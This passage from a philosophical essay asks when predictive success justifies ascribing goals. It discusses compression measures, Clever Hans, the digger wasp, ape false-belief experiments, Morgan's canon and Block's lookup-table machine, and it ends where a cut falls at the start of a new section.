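Biehl and Polani measure *apparent goal-directedness* by how much a compression program, such as one that makes zip files, can shorten the observer's record. They look for systems that seem both to act and to be goal-directed. The ball's smooth path is easy to compress, but the ball doesn't seem to act if the observer can remember where it was. A speck of dust jostled by molecules seems to act all the time, but its path hardly compresses. A thief guessing a safe's combination meets both conditions, because he does something different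 each time and never tries the same combination twice.

How much of the thief's pattern an observer finds depends on their methods. Suppose the safe has 1,000 combinations and he tries each one once, in random order. Recording 1,000 choices would take 9,966 bits if combinations could repeat, but an ideal code that used the fact that none do would need only 8,529. Ordinary compression programs work largely by finding repetitions, so they could easily miss this pattern.

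By the definition of an apparent action, an observer who remembers everything will never see one, because they never have the same memories twice. Even the speck of dust will stop seeming to act, although the observer is no better at predicting or understanding it.

Biehl and Polani introduce their idea with the example of people who once saw gods behind thunder and wind, and they claim to measure only appearances. Their caution matters if we want to treat appearances as evidence of goals, because a system that surprises us may be making choices, or we may have forgotten something that would have explained what it did.

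### Knowing who will win

Sometimes a system is much better at pursuing its goal than the observer is at working out how to reach it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, asks what he is predicting when he says that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can only guess that either player will make the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both. But he can predict that Kasparov will win the game.

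He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had started from a different house.

Such predictions can provide strong evidence. Suppose one person gives Kasparov an 80% chance of winning each game, and another, who knows nothing about the players, thinks a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely. If Kasparov wins, the odds shift by 2.4 to 1 in favour of the first person's view. If he wins ten games in a row, they shift by more than 6,000 to 1, even if neither person predicted any moves.

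But a prediction about the outcome tests several assumptions at once. Yudkowsky's passenger assumes the driver wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. If they end up at the harbour, he won't know which assumption was wrong. He also needs to decide in advance where they should end up, and by when. Otherwise he could explain away every odd turn as a short cut he doesn't understand.

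Some systems with no goals also have a final state that is easier to predict than their path. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a pinball machine, where the ball bounces unpredictably but always ends up at the bottom. The reader argues that we can prove this from the probability of each bounce, but that to predict Kasparov's win we would need to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his moves.

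This is true if the probabilities come from a weak player, who will often assign low probabilities to Kasparov's best moves. But someone who knew the correct probabilities for both players in every position could calculate who was likely to win without considering what either wanted. A better way to distinguish the driver from the pinball is to change the circumstances, as with Mr Gardner and the rolling rock. If the flight moves to a different airport, the driver will go there instead.

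Abram Demski's post *Vingean Agency* describes an extreme case, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict anyone cleverer than oneself. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, but he expects it to work at least as well as the best plan he can think of. For example, if Alice wants to reach the airport as fast as possible and Bob knows a way to get there in half an hour, he can predict that she will take no longer than that.

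Bob gains little by ascribing beliefs to Alice, because he never expects her to be mistaken. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that the cheese is probably on the left. Dennett's method uses beliefs and desires together, but Bob relies almost entirely on Alice's desires. One commenter on Demski's post replies that even a very intelligent agent may lack some evidence that the observer has. If Bob has secretly moved the cheese, he should expect Alice to look in the wrong place.

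Demski notes that this kind of agency vanishes if Bob becomes cleverer than Alice. He understands how ants find the food in his house, so from his point of view they have very little agency, though he still finds it easier to assume that they will reach the food. Another commenter doesn't see why this is a problem. Someone who could calculate the movement of every molecule wouldn't need Archimedes' principle to predict that a helium balloon will rise, but the principle would still be true.

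The balloon is a good comparison for anyone who thinks that only the practical licence depends on the observer. It is less helpful to someone who thinks that having goals means being unpredictable in this special way, because the ants would then stop having goals, relative to Demski, when he learned how they find food. Demski suggests that agency might instead be Vingean agency from *some* perspective. But a pinball might also qualify, from the perspective of someone who knows nothing about gravity and has noticed only that the ball always reaches the bottom.

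### Whose limits are they?

A weak chess player may predict Kasparov's moves and a beginner's moves equally badly. She mispredicts Kasparov because she can't work out the best move, and she mispredicts the beginner because he often can't find it himself. With a strong chess program, she will predict Kasparov much better but may not predict the beginner any better.

An observer who doesn't separate these cases can mistake her own limits for the system's. Orseau and colleagues allow agents to make mistakes, but they assume that the observer always calculates the best move correctly. If the weak player used their method with her own judgment of the best move, she would count many of Kasparov's finest moves as errors. She might even conclude that he was not trying hard to win. So a failed prediction counts as evidence against a goal only if the observer has good reason to trust her own idea of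 how to achieve it.

### Goals the observer cannot name

A better chess program won't help an observer predict a player's moves if the observer has never thought of the goal the player is pursuing. Similarly, a woman filling in her tax return has a goal, but her dog can't predict what she will write next because it has no idea what a tax return is.

An observer may be unable to detect even a goal that they could easily understand. Finzi and colleagues point out that the output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks random to anyone with realistic computing power who doesn't know the secret key. Suppose a courier uses such a generator to choose her route to the bank, so that robbers can't lie in wait for her. Her route is part of a careful plan, but a robber can only guess each turn. He could predict that she would arrive at the bank only if he already knew she was going there.

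An observer has no practical justification for ascribing a goal they can't state, because they can't use it to predict what the system will do. Failing to find a goal is weak evidence that the system has none if the observer has considered only a few possible goals, or if the system may be much cleverer than the observer.

Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) suggests a limit to how modest we should be about our ability to recognise goals. He asked whether there could be a language that nobody could translate into ours, even in part. To recognise sounds as speech, we have to interpret the speaker as believing and meaning certain things. If every attempt at interpretation failed, we would have no reason to think the sounds were speech. By the same reasoning, if no goal that we could ever state made sense of anything a system did, we would have no reason to say it had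 goals. Dennett similarly couldn't see why anyone would call beings intelligent if they never observed, predicted or communicated.

These arguments apply only when interpretation fails completely. The dog can't make sense of its owner's tax return, but it understands a great deal else about her, such as when she is about to go for a walk or open a tin of food. The three-year-old who hears his father discussing analytic truths is in a similar position. Both have good evidence that the adult has goals or beliefs, including some they can't grasp.

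If we can't interpret a system at all, we have no reason to ascribe goals to it, but it doesn't follow that it has none. An inner-state realist can say that it has goals we have missed. An interpretationist who makes an ideal human the standard interpreter has to deny that such goals exist. Dennett's definition of a pattern, however, would allow a system to have goals that only a cleverer observer could use to predict its behaviour.

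We might still find evidence of such goals by interfering with the system. Suppose a machine keeps some objects in an arrangement that means nothing to us. If we disturb the objects in many different ways, and the machine restores the same arrangement by a different method each time, we have some reason to think it is acting to produce that arrangement. We may never find out whether the arrangement is its final goal or a means to something we can't understand.

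## How reliable are people when they see goals?

An observer with little memory or computing power can miss a goal that a system has. People also make the opposite mistake and see goals in things that plainly have none. Their successful predictions are good evidence of a goal only if they would have noticed a wrong ascription, and several experiments show that they can easily fail to notice one.

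### The bullying triangle

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. To animate the shapes, they moved cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

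Thirty-three of the women described the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, for example that a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man and the two men fight. Only one woman used almost entirely geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at the end.

Heider and Simmel asked another 36 women to interpret the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the "house" to escape the fight. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, while one thought an angry mother was punishing her children for coming home late.

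We can't infer accuracy from this agreement, because the shapes were cardboard and had no temper. Heider and Simmel explained that they were studying what leads people to see behaviour in a certain way, not whether people see it correctly. Viewers could still be right about what a film's makers meant to show. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new films, each meant to depict a social plot that viewers could identify correctly or incorrectly.

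But people also see motives that nobody intended. When Heider and Simmel showed their film backwards to 44 women, all but two again described human actions, although questions such as what kind of person the big triangle was must have encouraged this. Their stories varied much more than those about the film shown forwards. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw a couple arguing over their child.

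People start to interpret moving shapes in terms of goals very early. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one, until they lost interest. Once the researchers removed the barrier, the infants looked longer when the circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, which they had never seen it do. Infants generally look longer at things they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the shorter route now that it could. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when nothing was in its way showed no such difference.

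These infants seem to assume that an agent will act efficiently, much as Dennett's recipe tells an observer to assume rationality. They may do so without any idea of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), by members of the same research group, contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. The researchers think that one-year-olds explain actions by their outcomes and only later add desires and beliefs. The experiment doesn't show how often the infants' expectations are right outside the laboratory. The circle had no goal, because the researchers had programmed its movements.

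### The horse who could add

In 1904, crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to see a horse called Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, count and do sums. Hans answered questions by tapping his foot, and got bread, carrots or sugar when he was right. Anyone who assumed that Hans knew the answer could usually predict how many times he would tap.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was getting help. *Clever Hans* describes how he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he didn't, so that tiredness couldn't explain the horse's failures. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

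| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of those in which he certainly couldn't. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and saw that he leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten made these movements involuntarily, and so did the other people whose questions Hans answered well. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number he liked by making the same movements on purpose.

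Von Osten's own tests show how misleading predictive success can be. He believed that Hans could hear questions that people only thought, and predicted that the horse would fail if something blocked the sound. Hans got 19 of 20 trials wrong when the "sound" was blocked, and all 28 right when it could supposedly reach him. Von Osten's theory was false, yet 47 of his 48 predictions were correct. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans could answer with the "sound" blocked, and even when Pfungst hadn't thought the question to him. Pfungst blamed von Osten's results on autosuggestion. Hans had tapped too many times in the failed trials, which is what would happen if a questioner who expected him to fail didn't give the signal to stop.

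Careless scoring could also have made von Osten's claims seem plausible. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 24% right when he certainly hadn't and 72% right in the doubtful cases. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as ones in which Hans couldn't see, which would have raised Hans's success rate "without seeing" to about 53%.

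Pfungst refuted the claim that Hans could do arithmetic, but not the claim that he had goals. When the blinders blocked his view, Hans tried hard to see the questioner. An observer could have predicted this by assuming that Hans wanted a carrot and that he had learned to get one by watching people. Pfungst had replaced the ascription of arithmetic with one that predicted Hans's behaviour better.

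### The wasp that keeps checking

People can also be too ready to conclude that an animal has no goals. The evidence comes from a popular story about the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stores paralysed crickets as food for its young. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

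Dennett used or mentioned the story repeatedly over thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who had moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But in 1879 Fabre also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged their crickets straight in after a few attempts.

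Later researchers had mixed results too. George and Elizabeth Peckham found that an American wasp changed her routine after they had moved her prey four times on one day, four on the next and seven on the last. In a 1985 study of 31 wasps, Jane Brockmann moved each wasp's prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for their prey and four stopped for other reasons.

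Going back inside may also be more useful than it looks. Some digger wasps turn round in the nest so that they can come out head first and grab their prey. Brockmann thought repeating the routine probably helped stop prey getting stuck in the nest.

Most of this was missing from the story by the time philosophers took it up. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold it in 1963, apparently from a book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' wasp, though the book mentions it in the same paragraph. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

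Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept repeating the wasp story. It suits those who think that minds are fundamentally different from machines, because the wasp turns out to have no mind, and it suits their opponents, because if wasps are machines then perhaps we are too. The story may also make the wasp look less like an agent, because the experimenter can make her repeat herself. Keijzer cites an experiment in which moving shapes that usually look alive stopped looking alive when viewers could control them.

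If Keijzer is right, people can stop seeing a goal for reasons that have little to do with whether the goal is there. A person can also be tricked into repeating a useless action, and we don't conclude that she never wanted anything. Stich's examples of faulty reasoning support the same point about belief. The forty repetitions count against the view that this wasp remembered what she had just checked, but she may still have been trying to store the cricket.

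### Does the ape know what the man believes?

Pfungst could test his explanation against von Osten's by using questioners who didn't know the answer. Researchers have found it much harder to test whether apes ascribe beliefs to others, as people do, because two competing explanations seem to predict the same behaviour.

The usual method is a *false-belief test*. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known version for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is. A child who knows that Sally is mistaken will answer "in the basket". Apes can't answer questions, and according to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, earlier tests designed for them had found no reliable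 evidence that they understood false beliefs.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, recorded where 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while they watched films. In one film, a man sees someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. Kong runs away while the man is gone to fetch a stick. The man then returns and walks up between the haystacks. An ape who expects him to act on his false belief should look at the haystack where he last saw Kong.

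In one film, 30 apes looked at either of two haystacks, and 20 of them looked first at the one where the man should have expected Kong to be. In a second film, about a stone hidden under a box, 17 apes looked first at the expected box and 5 at the other. If apes looked at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty. When the researchers repeated the haystack test with the same apes, the split was 19 to 12, which could easily have been chance. But the two rounds together favoured the expected haystack by more than chance would normally produce.

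The researchers also guarded against another Clever Hans. They asked 12 people to guess from the man's final movements alone which side he would choose, and their guesses were no better than chance. An eye tracker recorded the apes' looks and a computer program scored them, so nobody hoping for a particular result had to judge where an ape was looking.

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already raised an objection to experiments of this kind. An ape can't see a belief, so if it works out what the man believes, it must do so from what he does and where he looks, and then use the belief to predict his next action. Another ape might predict that action directly from his behaviour, without thinking about beliefs. In the haystack film, an ape that used only the rule that people search for things where they last saw them would look at the same haystack as an ape that worked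 out what the man believed.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the looks might not depend on seeing a person, because movements and other general cues could have drawn the apes' attention. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017) by replacing the characters with inanimate objects. The apes paid attention to the main events but showed no significant tendency to look at the "correct" place. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but the apes in the original test could still have been using a rule about how people behave.

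Heyes had also proposed a way to test for such rules. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues adapted it in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They introduced each of 47 apes to one of two white cloth barriers. The barriers looked identical from a distance, but close up an ape could see through one and not the other. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hides behind a barrier of this kind while Kong moves an object from one box to another and then takes it away.

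The man does the same thing in front of every ape, so apes that use a simple rule about his behaviour should all expect the same action. But an ape that draws on its own experience should expect the man to be mistaken only if it had found the barrier opaque.

Thirty apes looked at one of the boxes, and their first looks did not support this prediction. Of the 13 who knew the opaque barrier, 7 looked first at the box where the man last saw the object, as did 6 of the other 17. A difference this small could easily be chance. However, the apes who knew the opaque barrier spent longer looking at that box than at the other one, while the rest showed no clear preference. A difference in looking time this large between the groups would occur by chance about one time in thirty.

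Kano and colleagues note that looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in other studies. But in 2016 first looks were the main measure, and looking time showed no significant effect in the haystack film. When a positive result on either of two measures counts as success, researchers are more likely to get one by chance. So although the barrier study is cleverly designed, its evidence is only suggestive.

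A defender of behaviour rules could also revise the rule. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that apes might have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and might expect people to search where they last had a clear view. Like the desires ascribed to the lectern, this rule was devised to fit facts already known, so it would have to predict something new to deserve equal credit.

The apes might also keep track of where the man last encountered the object without understanding that he believes anything. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that people have a simple system like this as well as a full understanding of belief. The simple system should work when somebody is wrong about where an object is but fail when they are wrong about which object it is, so Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes with scenarios in which somebody mistakes one object for another.

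Attempts to repeat the human experiments behind these tests have mostly succeeded when the person sees the object move before leaving. They have mostly failed, with adults as well as infants, when the object moves only after the person leaves, as in the version Kano and colleagues used. Adults know that people can have false beliefs, so these failures are better evidence about the test than about what adults understand. Kano and colleagues point out that their version has now worked twice with apes, and Kano, Call and Krupenye defend the method in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*. Halina (2021) argues that different types of replication have different benefits. Showing the same apes the same film again can reveal whether a result was luck, for example, but finding out whether it depended on the film requires a different kind of test.

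### Should the lower explanation win?

Many psychologists would settle such disputes with *Morgan's canon*, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, an observer should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain it. This favours explaining the apes' actions by a rule about behaviour rather than an understanding of belief.

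Morgan's canon seems sensible for observers who see a love triangle in three moving pieces of cardboard. If people tend to ascribe goals too readily, a rule that makes them more cautious should make them more accurate. The canon's defenders usually cite Clever Hans.

Critics such as the primatologist Frans de Waal object that preferring the lower explanation is a bias too. Denying an animal an ability it has is as much a mistake as ascribing one it lacks, and the history of the digger wasp shows that people make both mistakes. A correction helps only if it is about as large as the error it corrects, and the canon includes no estimate of that error. A "lower" explanation need not be simpler either. One belief about what the man has seen might replace a long list of rules about doors, barriers and haystacks.

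Pfungst did not need Morgan's canon to show that Hans was following the questioner's movements. He tested Hans in a situation where a horse that could add would succeed and a horse that followed movements would fail, and Hans failed. When nobody can find such a situation, it is more honest to leave the question open than to accept the lower explanation.

### Predictions that could have failed

Hans's performances show why an observer needs to compare a description's success with that of a rival. Suppose one observer thinks Hans can add and expects him to be right 94% of the time, whether or not the questioner knows the answer. Another thinks Hans follows cues and expects him to be right 94% of the time when the questioner knows the answer, but only 10% when the questioner doesn't. A thousand performances with a questioner who knows the answer would not change the odds between these views.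 One wrong answer to a questioner who doesn't know would shift the odds towards cues by a factor of 15, and a second such answer would bring the total shift to a factor of 225.

This calculation was possible only because somebody had stated the rival explanation clearly enough to work out where it would fail. Von Osten's 47 successful predictions were such weak evidence because he was unknowingly cueing the horse. People who predict the behaviour of their own children, pets and colleagues are often in his position, because their expectations can affect that behaviour and they usually judge for themselves whether their predictions were right.

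A woman who thinks her dog knows the names of ten toys can test this at home. She can put the toys in another room, roll a ten-sided die to choose which name to call, and ask a friend who can't hear her to write down which toy the dog picks up. This prevents the dog from following her eyes to the right toy, and the friend can't give the dog the benefit of the doubt without knowing which name she called. A dog choosing at random would have less than a one in two million chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. A sceptic might then suggest that the dog treats "ball" as an order to fetch the ball, not as the ball's name. She could test that by teaching the dog to touch things with its nose, using only sticks and shoes, and then asking it to touch the ball.

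## Can a system be predictable as an agent without being one?

Careful tests can rule out luck or the owner's gaze as explanations of a dog's behaviour. But the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system might pass every behavioural test anyone could devise, so that an observer could always predict it by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and still have no mind.

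Block argued against the view that intelligence, by which he meant the ability to think at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Dennett doesn't hold quite this view, but he also makes having a mind depend on what a system does and would do, so Block's counterexample threatens both views.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block imagines a team of programmers with an enormous grant. They go through every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keep the ones that make sense as a conversation. To make the replies sound like one person's, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a keyboard and asked her silly questions. The machine then works as follows:

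1. The questioner types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The questioner types another sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth.
4. They continue like this until the hour is up.

An observer could predict this machine from the intentional stance. If the questioner asks Bertha for the fifth time whether she is a computer, the observer might expect an irritable reply, reasoning that she thinks she has already answered and wants to go home. But Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches strings, and if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

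The tests that excluded simpler systems don't exclude Block's machine. Putnam's rock failed because its labels covered only what the rock happened to do, whereas the machine also has replies to questions that nobody asks. It also seems to meet Bennett's unity condition, because its thousands of irritable replies may have nothing in common except that Bertha would want the questions to stop.

Block extends the argument from conversation to action. He imagines a robot whose eyes send it pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many pictures of a given size, and so finitely many sequences of them in an hour. Programmers could in principle list a movement for each sequence. The robot would go out for milk, and try another shop if the first was closed, by looking up each movement in the list.

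Block defends his verdict with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. An observer who took Jones for a brilliant player would predict his moves as well as she could predict a grandmaster's, but Jones got the trick from a comic book and may not understand the game at all.

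Block thinks a mind could work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information differently from human ones. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking up the response, isn't thinking.

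### More conversations than atoms

Suppose the questioner and the machine type 6,000 characters between them in an hour, using 26 letters and a space. There are 27 to the power of 6,000 possible strings, or about 10^8,588. Most are gibberish, so this is an upper limit on the number of conversations the machine has to store. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Block considers a smaller estimate, with 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences (a figure he admits is arbitrary) and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1,500 possible conversations. A more efficient machine would store a tree with only one reply to each remark, followed by a branch for each remark the questioner could make next. If the questioner types half of the sentences, the tree has about 10^750 final branches. Even if every atom in the universe could hold one reply, the machine would run out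 of atoms at the questioner's sixth remark.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Since no such machine could exist, anything that does converse sensibly for an hour must work in some other way. Dennett makes this point in terms of *combinatorial explosion*, the runaway growth in the number of possibilities. He notes that giving a system ten per cent more inputs, or more words to recognise, tends to make its insides many times more complicated. Yet the brain is finite, compact and fast, and can learn new words and theories almost without limit. Dennett concludes that although his criterion is stated only in terms of prediction, it severely restricts what a real believer can be like inside.

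This reply preserves the claim that predictive success can be evidence for ascribing goals or representations. Successful predictions alone can't distinguish a thinking system from Block's machine, because both would behave the same way. But the machine is physically impossible, so successful predictions are good evidence of some more economical organisation.

Successful prediction is weaker evidence that a system is an agent when the system has a narrower task. Chess programmers have built tables that list the best move in every position with up to seven pieces on the board. An opponent can predict the moves by assuming that the table wants to win, although the program that uses it only looks them up. Simple tricks can have a similar effect in conversation. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting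 key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A short, friendly conversation did not test the program, which rarely fooled anyone who set out to test it.

The impossibility of Block's machine is a much weaker defence of the constitutive licence, which is a claim about what having a goal *is*. Almost every animal with a heart also has kidneys, so a heartbeat is excellent evidence of kidneys, but having kidneys doesn't consist in having a heart. Block needs only a machine that could exist without contradiction to make the same point about minds. He suggests a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible, so that all the stored conversations would fit inside a head. People with minds just like ours could live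 there and chat to the machine. If the machine doesn't think, thinking isn't just a matter of behaving in the right way.

Dennett raised combinatorial explosion against Block at a conference in 1978. He told Block that he favoured a revised definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts the explosion. Block answered that this abandons the original view, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also found the revision ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get by, some cleverly compressed version of Block's machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our methods may work only because our problems are short enough.

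Block suspected that other counterexamples would follow. For example, a computer might calculate the movement of every particle in your body and use the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. It could do this for years by solving the same equations repeatedly, without a combinatorial explosion. Block believed that such a system wouldn't be thinking, though he admitted that his argument was incomplete. This example is less convincing than the first, because the calculation tracks everything in your brain and so might reproduce whatever organisation thinking requires.

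Dennett could keep his original definition and say that predictable systems need inner organisation in our universe, but that it isn't part of what it means to be a believer. He would then have to accept that Block's machine is a believer in any universe large enough to contain it. Cameron takes this option in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (2013). She defends a version of interpretationism on which a system has a thought if its behaviour provides enough evidence of it, or would do so in suitable circumstances. She accepts that her account implies that the machine is a thinker, but argues that we can discredit the intuition that it isn't one.

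We have some reason to distrust that intuition. Nobody can picture 10^750 branches, so we probably imagine something like a large filing cabinet. Block also warned that intuitions about strange minds are easy to manipulate. But he traced this one to the extreme simplicity of what the machine does, and adding more replies to its list doesn't change how it uses them.

### Whose goals are they?

Perhaps observers who see intelligence in the machine's replies are right that it exists and wrong only about where it is, because somebody had to work out what Bertha would say. Similarly, Clever Hans tapped out correct answers to sums that the questioner had done. On this view, predictive success is evidence of a mind somewhere in the history of the behaviour, but not necessarily in the system itself.

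This fits Block's description of the machine as a conduit for its programmers' intelligence. He compares it to a two-way radio, except that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, while the programmers finished their work before anyone asked it. But he doesn't think the programmers explain why the machine is mindless. If an identical machine came together by cosmic accident, there would be no intelligence behind its replies, and it would be just as mindless.

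In 1983, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls remotely. Byrne explains that the computer has a vast list of what a typical person would do, given any history and present stimulation. An observer could predict the body's behaviour as easily as they could predict a neighbour's, but Peacocke concluded that the body was "just a Martian marionette" and had no beliefs or desires.

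Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He thinks the distance and the Martians are distractions, because our opinion shouldn't change if someone shrank the computer and put it inside the body's skull. The body would then be much like Block's robot. If the computer only consults a list, it is hard to say that the goals belong to someone else, because they may not be anyone's.

The case would be different if a living Martian steered the body. Suppose she makes it walk into a shop because she wants to study chocolate. An observer who thinks the body wants chocolate will predict its movements correctly, but the desire is the Martian's. Motorists make the same harmless mistake when they say that the van in front wants to turn left. The van's movements are good evidence that something wants to turn left, but they don't show that the van does.

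An interpretationist might reply that observers should first check whether somebody else is controlling the system. Byrne points out that they would then already need to know whether the controller is a real thinker. The Martians might be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians, so an observer couldn't be sure of having found a mind without tracing the control back to its source.

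### The right causes inside

Searle would say that Block's machine has no intrinsic intentionality, but critics of the predictive criterion still need to explain what gives a system goals of its own. The most direct answer is that its behaviour must have the right kind of causes. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This richness may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more about it.

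In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give a fuller list, describing agency as a set of connected capacities: representing the world and one's options, having goals, working out how valuable each option is likely to be, choosing, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start work when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton are willing to call both agents of a very limited kind, unlike a grain of sand that happens to drift along the same path as the larva.

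This account explains why Jones isn't a chess genius, since nothing in him compares one move with another. It also explains the evidential licence, because a system that can compare options and learn from its mistakes is more likely to succeed in unfamiliar situations than one that can't.

It is hard to say which organisation an agent needs without excluding minds that work differently from ours. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a precise test in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They divide systems into those that simply react, those that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They think only systems of the last kind can be agents, and that not all of those are. But if a drug stopped a woman's brain from changing its rules for ten minutes while she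 was reaching for a glass of water, she would presumably still want the water.

### The right history

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan look to a system's past for the difference between being an agent and only being predictable as one. Millikan argued in 1984 that the purpose of an organ or behaviour is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it still exists. Hearts are for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping blood is what helped earlier animals survive. In a 1988 book, Dretske gave learning a similar role within an animal's lifetime. When a rat learns to press a bar for food, a brain state that indicates the bar is present comes to control the rat's movements because pressing the bar has brought food before.

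The strongest version of the historical account holds that a system has a goal if it behaves as it does *because* that behaviour led to a certain result in the past. This helps with the mouse that supposedly hates cheese and always chooses what it expects to be worst. If mice run towards cheese because doing so fed them or their ancestors, then their goal is to get food, however an observer labels the numbers in their heads. The account also allows for failure, because when a frog swallows a lead pellet, the purpose of its behaviour is still to catch food.

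The hardest case for this view is an accidental duplicate. In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Anyone who could predict Davidson's behaviour could predict the copy's, but Davidson, though an interpretationist himself, denied that the copy would have any thoughts. He argued that it couldn't recognise his friends because it had never met them.

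Davidson's conclusion is plausible for memories of friends, but less so for simple desires. When the copy's body runs short of water, it goes to the tap, and if the tap is dry, it tries another. A doctor who examined it would find nothing missing. A defender of the historical account can answer that a perfect copy of a banknote isn't money if no bank issued it. But people decide what counts as money, and thirst doesn't seem to depend on a decision or on how the body came to exist. Dretske can allow the copy to acquire desires as it learns, but then it would start wanting water at some point in its first few days without anyone, including the copy, noticing a difference.

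Accidental duplicates are far too unlikely to undermine the evidential licence. But if Davidson was right about his copy, they are a counterexample to the constitutive licence, just like Block's machine.

### Keeping oneself going

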